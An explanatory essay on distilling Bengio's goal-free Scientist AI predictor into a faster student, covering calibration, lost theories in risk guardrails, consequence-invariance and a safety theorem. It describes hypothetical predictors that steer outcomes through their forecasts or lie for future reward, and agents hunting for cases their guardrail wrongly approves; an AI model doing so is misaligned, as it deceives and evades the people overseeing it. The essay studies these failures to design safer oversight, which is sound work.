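# Do safety properties survive distilling a goal-free predictor into a question-answering student?

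## From a posterior sampler to a network that answers questions

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true while having no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the design in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach objectives. The Scientist AI's ideal answer to a question is an average over all the theories that could explain the available data, weighted by how probable each theory is. Computing that average from scratch for every question would take far too long, so the designers want to train a neural network to give the averaged answer directly.

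In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Much of the Scientist AI's appeal is that its slow, averaging teacher gives probabilities that match the evidence and does not choose answers for their effects. But people would put their questions to the student, which can lose properties of the teacher or acquire new ones.

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, runs the project. Bengio founded it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine piece from November 2026. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported a campaign to increase the staff to more than 200. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The first planned application is a guardrail that blocks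 another AI system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### A wet lawn

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass to explain why the averaging is hard. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but harder to estimate the chance that it rained from the fact that the grass is wet, because snow, sleet or a sprinkler could also have wet it.

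For example, suppose it rains on one night in four, and a sprinkler runs on one night in five, whatever the weather. Either one always wets the lawn, and nothing else does. The pavement across the street has a 90% chance of being wet if it rained and a 10% chance if it did not. One morning the lawn is wet, and someone asks whether the pavement is wet too.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of a wet lawn | Score (prior × likelihood) | Posterior | Chance of wet pavement |
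|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 90% |
| Sprinkler only | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 37.5% | 10% |
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 90% |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The prior is the probability of a theory before anyone looks at the lawn. The likelihood is the probability of what was then observed, assuming the theory is true. Multiplying them gives each theory a score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, here 0.40, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the evidence.

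A posterior sampler is a model that draws theories with frequencies close to their posterior probabilities. Over many draws, it would return "rain only" about half the time and "rain and sprinkler" about one time in eight. The posterior predictive averages the theories' answers to a question, weighting each answer by its theory's posterior probability. For the pavement, that is 0.5 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% + 0.125 × 90%, or 60%.

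Someone who settled on the single best theory, rain only, would have answered 90%. Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a safety hazard. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, they want the network to give the averaged probability of harm. Ordinary training allows it to put all its weight on either explanation instead.

The number of theories to add up grows from four with two yes-or-no causes to more than a billion with thirty. The causal structure may also be unknown, and ten variables can be joined by arrows, without loops, in about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The sum of the scores, called the normalizing constant or partition function, then becomes impossible to compute exactly. Drawing theories at random and averaging their predictions avoids the full sum but converges slowly. In the lawn example, an average over 100 draws typically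 misses the true 60% by about four percentage points, and reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws. All this work has to be repeated for each new question.

### The world model and the inference machine

The 2025 design has two networks. The world model generates theories, each a set of statements with arrows from causes to effects. Its target distribution is the posterior, under a prior that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

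For training the world model, Bengio and colleagues point to GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which are trained to sample objects in proportion to a given score. In the lawn example, such a network needs only the scores 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, not their sum, which is the part that becomes unmanageable. Unlike a GFlowNet, a network trained to maximize the score would return "rain only" on every draw. So far, researchers have used these methods on short theories in particular domains, with networks far smaller than the leading AI models. The accuracy of the resulting samplers has to be determined by experiment.

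Once the world model can sample theories, its samples become synthetic training data. One sample might record that it rained, the sprinkler stayed off, and the lawn and pavement are wet. Among the samples with a wet lawn, about 60 in 100 also have a wet pavement. A network trained to predict the pavement from the lawn, using the usual logarithmic loss that penalizes low probability on the true outcome, does best by answering 60%. The network thus learns the average over theories without anyone computing the sum. Developers can also mix in real data, and the GFlowNet literature has other objectives that reach zero only when the network's conditional probabilities are exactly right.

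This is amortized inference, which moves computation from query time to training. The network is trained once and then answers each probabilistic query quickly, without a fresh calculation. The designers also allow additional computation at run time, in which the system generates explanations to refine a quick first estimate.

The stated reason for having two networks is that describing how the world works can take far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can play it perfectly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. If the same holds for the world, real data only has to be rich enough to identify the leading theories. Only computing power would then limit the number of examples available to train the inference machine.

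The inference machine also influences the world model. Scoring a theory requires the likelihood of the data under it, which for a large theory is an intractable sum. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the inference machine estimate this likelihood. They expect this to favour theories that require little computation to reason with, much as chemists use chemical approximations because the equations of quantum physics are unusable for large molecules. This makes the student harder to audit, because its errors can enter the scores that shape the teacher, and the two may then agree even though both are wrong.

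### Distillation and soft targets

Distillation got its name from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They faced a problem like the one above. An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, usually beats any single member but takes too much computation to run for millions of users. Hinton and his colleagues trained one smaller network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged output.

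The student in that paper learns from soft targets, meaning the teacher's full set of probabilities, where ordinary training supplies only the correct label. The authors' illustration is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than to "carrot", and those ratios carry information about what resembles what. To make the small probabilities count for more in training, the teacher's raw scores z are divided by a temperature T before conversion into probabilities:

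p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher T flattens the distribution, and the student and teacher use the same T during training. The student practises matching the teacher on a set of questions called the transfer set. This set can be the teacher's original training data or a different collection, with or without correct labels.

In these terms, the inference machine is a student of the world model, although the paper does not call this step distillation. In practice, it differs from distillation with soft targets because each simulated morning supplies only a hard target, wet or dry pavement, and the 60% emerges only over many mornings. A teacher that had already done the averaging could supply "60%" as a soft target in one example. The transfer set in the 2025 design consists of the situations that the world model's draws happen to cover.

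The same paper proposes two other kinds of student network. To help choose scientific experiments, the Scientist AI would compute how much an experiment's outcome should reveal about the competing theories. The logarithm of a ratio of probabilities would be the training target for a separate, faster estimator, which would then help train a network that proposes experiments. The paper also cites Hinton, Vinyals and Dean when it suggests distilling narrow AIs, each specialised in one domain of science, from a general Scientist AI. These narrow systems would "inherit generalization properties" of the larger non-agentic one. That phrase concerns how well the student handles new cases, and leaves open whether the student also inherits calibration and the absence of goals.

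### One Predictor and an Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network, the Predictor, with no separate world model to generate its training data. The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability of y. The paper requires a training objective J that is zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Training therefore targets the posterior itself, and more computation should bring the network closer to it. The paper leaves the choice of J open.

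The training data also change. A sentence from a web page is entered as a record that somebody wrote it, with its source and date, while measurements, program outputs and proofs are entered as facts. For example, it can be certain that a neighbour said it rained but uncertain whether it did. Whether it rained is then a latent statement, one whose truth nobody observed and the Predictor has to estimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasted this with ordinary language models, which he thinks can only be asked what a person would say.

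The Explainer is a generative model that proposes latent statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor supplies their truth values. During training, these proposals help the Predictor learn to estimate facts that no record states. After training, they allow a slower kind of answer that the authors expect to be more coherent. The Predictor can answer a question about the pavement with a number in one pass, which they call "system 1" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. In "system 2", the Explainer proposes "it rained last night" and "the sprinkler ran", and the Predictor draws truth values for both and estimates the pavement's state given those values. The system then averages the estimates over several such rounds.

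In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the same pair as a neutral estimator and a free generator. The generator is allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator judges them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The overview proposes training it from random weights, on the grounds that a random network has no coherent goals. The technical paper also rules out starting the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, except in comparison experiments.

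Most of this is still specification. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting raw text into attributed records but no finished algorithm, and they list empirical validation as future work. Fornasiere's overview says the work is under way and that each component will be evaluated in turn.

### Where a student remains or could return

The 2026 pipeline has three stages: preparing the data, predicting, and deploying the answers behind a guardrail. None of them hands a finished teacher's answers to a fresh student. The nearest thing is a construction that Bengio and colleagues offer as one way of keeping the effects of answers out of the training signal. It splits the objective in two:

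J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

D is the dataset. Q_past covers answers about the data and their causes, Q_future covers answers about what happens once the system is in use, and sg (stop-gradient) holds its contents fixed while the other answers adjust. In the lawn example, the estimate that it rained would affect the forecast for tomorrow's pavement, but a poor forecast could not change the estimate about the rain. Some of the Predictor's answers therefore act as teacher to the rest, though unlike in ordinary distillation, teacher and student belong to one Predictor and train together. The construction has not yet been analysed against the formal version of consequence-invariance, the requirement that training neither reward nor select a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers.

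The number of Predictor calls needed for averaging could bring back a fuller kind of distillation. Suppose an averaged answer takes 50 rounds with five latent statements each. With one call to the Predictor for every statement and one for the final question, the answer requires 300 calls. The guardrail must also compare the probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. If both probabilities are averaged too, releasing one number requires 900 calls. For a company that wants to check every action of a busy AI agent, the obvious remedy would be to run the slow procedure on a large collection of questions in advance, store the averaged answers, and train the fast pass to reproduce them. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's program, improved in much the same way, by training its network to predict the moves that its own slower search selected.

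Bengio and his co-authors do not propose this for the Predictor. Their notation would not show the change, because Q(y | x) stands for both the fast answer and the averaged answer. The slow mode is easier to inspect because a judgment that something is safe comes with a chain of statements whose probabilities must be consistent. Bengio and colleagues argue that a harmful conclusion is harder to sustain through such a chain than in a bare number. A student trained only on the final numbers would give its answers without a chain to inspect.

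In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. A student that is smaller as well as faster than its very capable teacher might fail that condition even if it copied the teacher well on the transfer set, because a clever agent's proposals may lie well outside that set.

A student could also be trained from an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, which would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He warned that a policy trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong. A student trained to imitate the agentic Scientist AI's choices would have goals by design, so the question would be whether it also has unintended ones.

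### Calibration and the absence of goals

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated model gives a probability p, a share p happens:

P(event happens | stated probability = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a model's outputs, so an evaluator can measure it from a list of answers and a list of what then happened, without knowing how the model works. It is also a weaker requirement than matching the posterior. In the example, the pavement is wet on 30% of all mornings, so a student that ignored the lawn and said "30%" every day would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

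Fidelity, the closeness of the student's outputs to the teacher's, is a separate property. If it rains every other night but the prior gives rain a one-in-four chance, a faithful student will reproduce the teacher's error. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor itself can make such errors. They call it "honest" in the sense that it reports the posterior, which can be mistaken when the prior is bad or the data are thin. For safety, they add a condition on confident errors, since a good average can hide a few disastrous answers. With a tolerance of 10%, an answer above 95% counts as a failure if the posterior is below 90%, and the share of such failures should shrink towards zero as training continues. A student meant to serve as a guardrail would have to pass this test as well as the one based on averages.

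Whether a model is goal-free depends on how its outputs are selected. The 2025 paper analyses this using three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred outcome. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. The paper argues that the dangers it warns of require all three. Its proposal keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and restricts affordances by allowing a single correct output for each question, the posterior probability.

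That last restriction holds strictly only at the perfect solution. A real network falls somewhat short of it, so its answers can be biased in one direction or another. A student is subject to both the teacher's error in approximating the posterior and its own error in approximating the teacher.

Suppose a gardener uses the answer about the pavement to decide whether to switch off the sprinkler, and a student gives 50% where the teacher gives 60%. The student may fit the teacher badly in that region, or its training may have favoured answers that keep the sprinkler running. The number is the same in either case, and a calibration test cannot distinguish the two kinds of student on questions where both agree with the teacher.

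The choice of training loss can determine whether the student has a preference, before anyone tests for one. Bengio and colleagues say that an ordinary classifier trained on log likelihood is not goal-directed, but that one which artificially gives double weight to one class has a preference. By that standard, an engineer who trains a guardrail student to count missed dangers twice as heavily as false alarms gives it a preference that its teacher lacked.

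## Theory: what copying the teacher guarantees about calibration

When a student trains on answers from sampled theories, its training loss is lowest if it gives the teacher's averaged answer to every question. The proof covers only the match between student and teacher. A student that matches the teacher also copies its errors, and large errors on rare questions barely change the average loss.

### Why the average is the optimum

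Each training example comes from two draws. For a question x, the teacher draws a theory τ with probability q(τ | x), and that theory then produces an answer y with probability p(y | x, τ). The student sees the answer but not the theory. Over many draws, answer y turns up with frequency

t(y | x) = Σ_τ q(τ | x) p(y | x, τ)

which is the teacher's averaged prediction. The logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log s(y | x), where s is the probability that the student gave to the answer that came up. Its expected value for question x is

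−Σ_y t(y | x) log s(y | x) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ s)

The entropy H(t) measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. KL(t ‖ s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y t log(t / s). It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest at s = t.

In the lawn example, a student that correctly answers 60% has an expected loss of 0.673 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The expected loss is 0.693 for an answer of 50% and 0.984 for 90%.

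In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) applied the same algebra to networks trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a prior. They proved that the best such network gives the exact posterior predictive if some setting of its weights can represent it. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) restated the theorem and noted that it does not show whether a given architecture can learn the posterior predictive. In their tests, small transformers came very close to known posteriors, while simple feed-forward networks of similar size failed badly.

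Soft targets, which give the teacher's probability directly (such as 60%), lead to the same optimum. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves this and shows how exact probabilities help during training. Once the student matches an exact teacher, no example moves it away. With sampled answers, each wet or dry morning moves the student's 60% up or down, so the student keeps fluctuating around the optimum. The convergence proofs assume that every flat point on the loss surface is a global minimum, which need not be true for real networks.

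They also analyzed a teacher whose stated probabilities contain random errors. By their formulas, these noisy probabilities still work better than sampled answers if the variance of the errors is below roughly the probability itself. For a 1% chance of harm, that allows a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. If the teacher averages 100 independent draws, the standard deviation is only about one point, so storing averaged answers should make distillation more stable.

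### Three gaps between the student and the world

For a yes-or-no question, let s be the student's probability, t the teacher's, p the true posterior predictive and w the actual frequency in the world. The triangle inequality gives

|s − w| ≤ |s − t| + |t − p| + |p − w|

The terms on the right are the copying error, the sampler error and the posterior error. Distillation works on the copying error alone.

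Pinsker's inequality converts the training loss into a bound on that error:

|s − t| ≤ √(KL(t ‖ s) / 2)

Divergences have to be converted to gaps before they are added, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If the average divergence over the transfer set is 0.0002 nats, the average gap between student and teacher is at most one percentage point. Halving that bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. To get the divergence from the loss, an evaluator has to subtract the teacher's entropy. The loss on the lawn question is 0.68, but only 0.007 of that is divergence, which corresponds to a gap of at most six percentage points. If the teacher supplies only sampled answers, the evaluator has to estimate the entropy.

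The sampler error is the distance between the teacher's average and the average an exact posterior would give. Morad and his co-authors model a teacher's errors as noise with a mean of zero, which averages out over many examples. A sampler that never draws one of the plausible theories is wrong in the same direction every time, so their result does not cover this case.

The posterior error depends on the prior and the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that this error disappears in the long run if the observations are independent draws from one true theory and the prior gives that theory some probability within a countable set of distinct theories. The posterior then eventually concentrates on the true theory. If the set lacks the true theory, the posterior can instead settle on the theories closest to it in KL divergence.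 More computing power does not reduce the posterior error. The safety theorem in the 2026 Predictor paper does not cover this error, because Bengio and colleagues measure the probability of harm under the posterior, so the theorem excludes hazards that the data do not reveal.

### A theory the teacher has lost

Suppose an AI agent wants to release a chemical into a reservoir, and a guardrail has to estimate the risk. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at 0.01. Theory B has a posterior probability of 0.1 and puts it at 0.9. The right answer is

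0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

Now suppose the sampler has lost theory B, so it draws A every time and teaches the student a probability of 1%. The student copies this perfectly, so its divergence from the teacher is zero and its training curve looks ideal. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the release at the full posterior's 9.9% but allow it at the student's 1%. If B is true, the student's estimate is too low by 89 percentage points. None of that error comes from copying, 8.9 points come from the sampler, and the other 80.1 arise because even the full posterior favoured A.

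If A is true, the answer of 1% is exactly right and the correct posterior looks overcautious, so outcomes can make the damaged student look better than it is. Across many unrelated questions, a tester would notice that harm follows answers of 1% about 10% of the time. But if one fact about the chemical decides hundreds of questions, all of those outcomes come from the same world, and under the posterior there is a 90% chance that the lost theory doesn't matter in that world.

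In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio divides a sampler's errors into missing theories, spurious theories and slightly wrong probabilities, and considers missing theories by far the most dangerous. Drawing more samples does not expose them, because the network hardly ever draws a theory if it assigns that theory almost no probability. He worries less about spurious theories, because they mostly add false alarms. That holds for the rule he has in mind, which rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm. But when a student learns averages, spurious theories can also lower the estimated risk. If half of the teacher's draws came from a spurious theory that puts the risk at 1%, the taught answer would fall from 9.9% to about 5.5%.

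His remedies apply to the teacher. One is to also draw candidate theories from a second, more exploratory generator. Another is to give the sampler the theories people have already written down, so that it misses only those that human science has also missed. Distillation cannot replace either remedy, because no training example reflects theory B.

When developers train a student partly on real outcomes and partly on the teacher's answers, its optimal prediction is a weighted average of the two. If B is true and each source has half the weight, the student moves from 1% to 45.5%. This works for pavements, where outcomes are plentiful, but developers will probably have few or no outcomes for the catastrophes a guardrail is meant to prevent.

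Losing a theory also matters for the 2026 safety argument. Bengio and his co-authors limit that argument to harms that require either many coordinated underestimates of risk or very large ones, and they argue that networks with such patterns are rare at every level of training loss. They extend this to ordinary approximation errors. But a sampler without theory B underestimates the risk of every action that is dangerous according to B, so a single omission produces many coordinated underestimates. Whether this pattern is rare depends on how often trained samplers lose theories, which experiments have to measure.

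### Rare questions and epistemic caution

Even with a perfect teacher, a low average loss leaves room for confident mistakes. Suppose one question makes up a millionth of the transfer set, and the teacher answers 0.5 where the student answers 0.001. The divergence on that question is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

After weighting, the average loss rises by about 0.0000028 nats. A random test of a million questions has a 37% chance of not containing the question.

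A student with an average divergence of 0.0002 nats keeps the average gap within one point, but it could still make an error of 2.76 nats on one question in 14,000. A guardrail checking a million actions a day could then make about 70 of these errors daily.

Bengio and colleagues call their condition on confident errors epistemic caution. Let Q be the Predictor's answer, P_n the posterior after n observations and ρ the tolerance. An answer fails if

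Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ

If the teacher's 0.5 is the true posterior, the student's 0.001 fails at a tolerance of 10%. The answer of 0.01 in the chemical example passes at 10%, because the posterior of 0.099 is slightly under 0.1, but fails at 5%. Full epistemic caution requires the share of failures to vanish at every tolerance.

The proof that the Predictor meets this condition is short and relies on a convergence assumption. As training continues, a margin δ is assumed to shrink to zero, along with the share of questions on which Q and P_n differ by more than δ. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2, so once δ is smaller than that, every failing question belongs to this shrinking share. The proof therefore adds little to the assumption, which the paper does not derive from a particular training method. The assumption is even stronger for a distilled student,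 because both the copying error and the sampler error would have to vanish.

The paper warns that its guarantee is "distributional", meaning that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. It compares this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions, and suggests wider safety margins for critical uses. For instance, if the limit is 5% and the typical error is two points, a guardrail would approve only actions rated below 3%. This margin handles small errors, but the guardrail would still approve an action rated 1% or 0.1%, even if that rating were far too low.

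The guarantee also depends on how questions are weighted. Epistemic caution weights them by how often they arise in use, whereas the distillation loss weights them by how often they appear in the transfer set. If the rare question is a thousand times as common in use as in the transfer set, its contribution to the average divergence grows from 0.0000028 to 0.0028 nats. If it is missing from the transfer set, the student can give any answer to it without affecting the loss. An AI agent that searches for actions its guardrail wrongly approves would make such questions more common in use.

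### Small students and the direction of the divergence

The proof of the optimum assumed that the student could represent the teacher's averages. A smaller network may not be able to, and then reaching the lowest loss it can does not guarantee even calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The "no" cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the equally numerous "yes" cases from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, where they overlap, the true chance of a "yes" is 50%, but the best-fitting curve rises from about 19% to 81%, so cases it rates at 75% are "yes" only half the time. The curve could have been flat at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but its loss would have been higher.

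Błasiok and his co-authors also found that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as turning every 75% into 50%, would lower the loss. Large neural networks can usually learn such a relabelling with a few extra layers. The authors think this is why networks trained until no easy gains remain often turn out well calibrated. They attribute the poor calibration of older image classifiers to small datasets that the networks had memorized. A student of the Scientist AI's world model could train on as many fresh samples as its developers can pay for, which removes that cause, though its calibration would still be relative to the teacher's answers.

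Limited capacity can also produce a student like the one that answered "30%" every morning, calibrated but of little use. Suppose a small student cannot tell apart 100 equally common kinds of request. The teacher assigns a 1% risk of harm to 99 of them and a 90% risk to the last. The student minimizes its loss by answering 1.9%, the average, every time. If the teacher's numbers are correct, 1.9% of these requests do lead to harm, so the student is calibrated, but a guardrail with a 5% limit would let the dangerous kind through.

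The ordinary distillation loss minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(t ‖ s), which gives the 1.9%. Developers can also minimize the reverse, KL(s ‖ t). Forward KL is large where the teacher gives an outcome meaningful probability and the student gives it almost none. Reverse KL is large where the student gives probability to an outcome that has almost none under the teacher, and it penalizes omissions only slightly. In the example of the 100 requests, minimizing reverse KL averages the teacher's log-odds and gives about 1.1%, so the dangerous minority barely affects the answer.

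The difference is clearer when the answer is a quantity. Suppose the teacher gives a 90% chance that a river's level will stay the same and a 10% chance that it will rise by 100 centimetres, each give or take one centimetre. The student can only output a single bell curve.

| | Centre of the curve | Standard deviation | Chance of a rise of 90 cm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | two peaks, at 0 and 100 cm | 1 cm around each peak | 10% |
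| Student, forward KL | 10 cm | 30 cm | 0.4% |
| Student, reverse KL | 0 cm | 1 cm | practically 0% |

Reverse KL drops the flood theory altogether, which adds only about 0.1 nats to the loss. Forward KL widens the curve to cover both theories, but most of the probability then falls on changes that neither theory predicts, and the curve still understates the chance of a flood by a factor of about 26. The direction of the divergence determines what kind of error a student with limited capacity makes. With enough capacity, either direction leads to the teacher's exact answer.

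Forward KL averages over draws from the distribution that the network should match. This is easy in distillation, because developers can sample from the teacher. It is harder when they train the teacher itself, because they can score a proposed theory but have no ready supply of draws from the posterior. Reverse KL averages over the network's own draws, so a theory that the network never samples adds nothing to the training signal. Minority theories are therefore more at risk when developers train the teacher than when they train a student to copy its answers, provided that the student is large enough.

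### What the average leaves out

A student that copies the average perfectly still has less information than its teacher. In the chemical example, 9.9% is the average of two theories that strongly disagree. For another chemical, a single well-established theory might put the risk at 9.9%, and the student would give the same answer. More research could move the first answer close to 1% or 90%, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in the second, which comes from chance in the world.

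Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two kinds with a formula that needs each theory's own prediction:

uncertainty about the theory = H(average prediction) − average of H(each theory's prediction)

For the first chemical, the entropy of the averaged answer is 0.323 nats, while the entropies of the individual theories average 0.083. The remaining 0.240 nats, about three quarters of the total, come from not knowing which theory is right. For the second chemical, that part is zero. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020) also note in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* that standard distillation erases this decomposition.

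The loss matters because a student that has only the 9.9% average cannot apply the cautious guardrail rule that Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2024 paper. They compare the posterior to a committee in which averaging lets the majority outvote the one unidentified member with the correct theory. Their rule instead uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. In the chemical example, the products are 0.009 for A and 0.09 for B, so the guardrail would use B's estimate of 90%. Under the paper's assumptions for independent data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk once there are enough observations, although the theorem does not give that number.

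Malinin and colleagues solve this by training a student to output a distribution over the teacher's possible predictions. They use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probabilities, and acknowledge that it may be too simple to capture every pattern of disagreement. Lindqvist and colleagues' more general version preserved the decomposition and predicted about as well as ordinary distillation. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) adds that the approach is useful only if the ensemble's members disagree and are not overconfident. A sampler that has lost theory B shows no disagreement, so even this student would show no uncertainty about the theory.

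The 2026 Predictor could keep the information in another way, because it can also estimate the probability that a theory is true. A transfer set could include "is theory B true?" and "would the release do harm if theory B is true?" alongside the question about harm. A student that learned all three answers would still have the 10% and 90% estimates behind its 9.9% estimate of harm.

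## Theory: whether a student of a goal-free teacher can acquire goals

A student trained only to match a goal-free teacher gets no reward for bringing about one outcome rather than another. This removes the most direct way for the student to acquire goals, but other ways remain. The transfer set can fail to determine how the student answers some questions, and developers can choose between finished students based on their effects on users.

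In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a safety theorem that is the most detailed argument that a predictor would stay free of goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced it as a new mathematical framework. The theorem concerns a Predictor trained directly towards the posterior, so each premise needs to be checked again for a student.

### Consequence-invariance

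The theorem's central requirement is that the training loss, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which checkpoint (saved version) to release must not favour a network because of the actual or expected effects of people seeing its answers. The network may still learn to predict such effects, for example that publishing an 80% chance of a bank's failure would start a run on the bank. But developers may not prefer one network over another because its forecasts caused fewer runs.

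The rule even excludes rewards for future accuracy. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, a predictor rewarded for being right later could gain by lying now, if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Training therefore uses only data that already exist, and later observations can be used only in a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues formalize the requirement as a symmetry. Imagine shuffling all possible worlds so that the past stays the same and the prior probabilities do not change. One such shuffle swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ is the shuffle, then σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question:

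(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every such shuffle σ, and a loss J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A loss that gave a bonus for making heads come up would not be consequence-invariant, because swapping heads and tails would change the score. A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the step between their shuffled versions.

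The exact posterior passes the test, since the shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A useless predictor that answers 50% to everything also passes. A real network will almost certainly fail at the start of training, because its errors are lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the loss and the training process, and the authors concede that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

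Their main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The system publishes a probability that the next step goes right, and that number becomes the true probability as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one to publish. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could publish 75% when the marker is left of +5 and 25% when it is right of +5.

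The shuffle that swaps left and right rules out the steering predictor. It requires the chance of a step right at −3 to equal the chance of a step left at +3, but the steering predictor gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second. The protection is incomplete, because a predictor that steers the marker towards 0 passes the same test. In general, the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries of the world the system's questions can express.

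### The safety theorem

The theorem defines danger by effects, so a network without any goals can count as dangerous. The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare the posterior probability of H when the Predictor operates behind its guardrail with the posterior probability when the system withholds every answer. The Predictor is dangerous if operating it raises the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a limit called A_safe. For example, if A_safe is 0.5 and H has a 1% chance when the system withholds every answer, operating the Predictor can raise that chance to about 1.6% without counting as dangerous.

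Bengio and colleagues next sort all possible predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If one predictor in 10¹² is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion.

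The proof is simple algebra and does not depend on how neural networks learn. In each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed this product either. With finitely many bands, some finite C_bad always exists, because no share can exceed 100%. The theorem is therefore informative only if C_bad is far below 1/R_shell, and according to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice.

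They expect a small C_bad because of consequence-invariance. Without a signal that points towards dangerous predictors, training could favour them only by accident, for instance if they had unusually large gradients.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. But the theorem compares the trained network with random networks in the same loss band, and a random network with a very low loss would already be highly capable. Showing that dangerous networks are rare among all random networks is not enough, because accurate networks are also extremely rare and training still produces them.

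### Ten thousand coordinated errors

The case for a small R_shell rests on how many errors a serious harm requires. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with H as severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. They suppose that harming each user takes 100 critical replies, all of which the guardrail wrongly approves. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

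0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper presents the 1% as illustrative, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the tiny result does. If the errors fall into ten independent groups, and each group occurs all together or not at all, the share is 10⁻²⁰. If one false belief, such as the belief that flattery never harms anyone, causes all 10,000 errors, the share is 1%. The sampler that lost theory B in the chemical example made linked errors like these, and traits that a student picks up from its teacher could also cause them.

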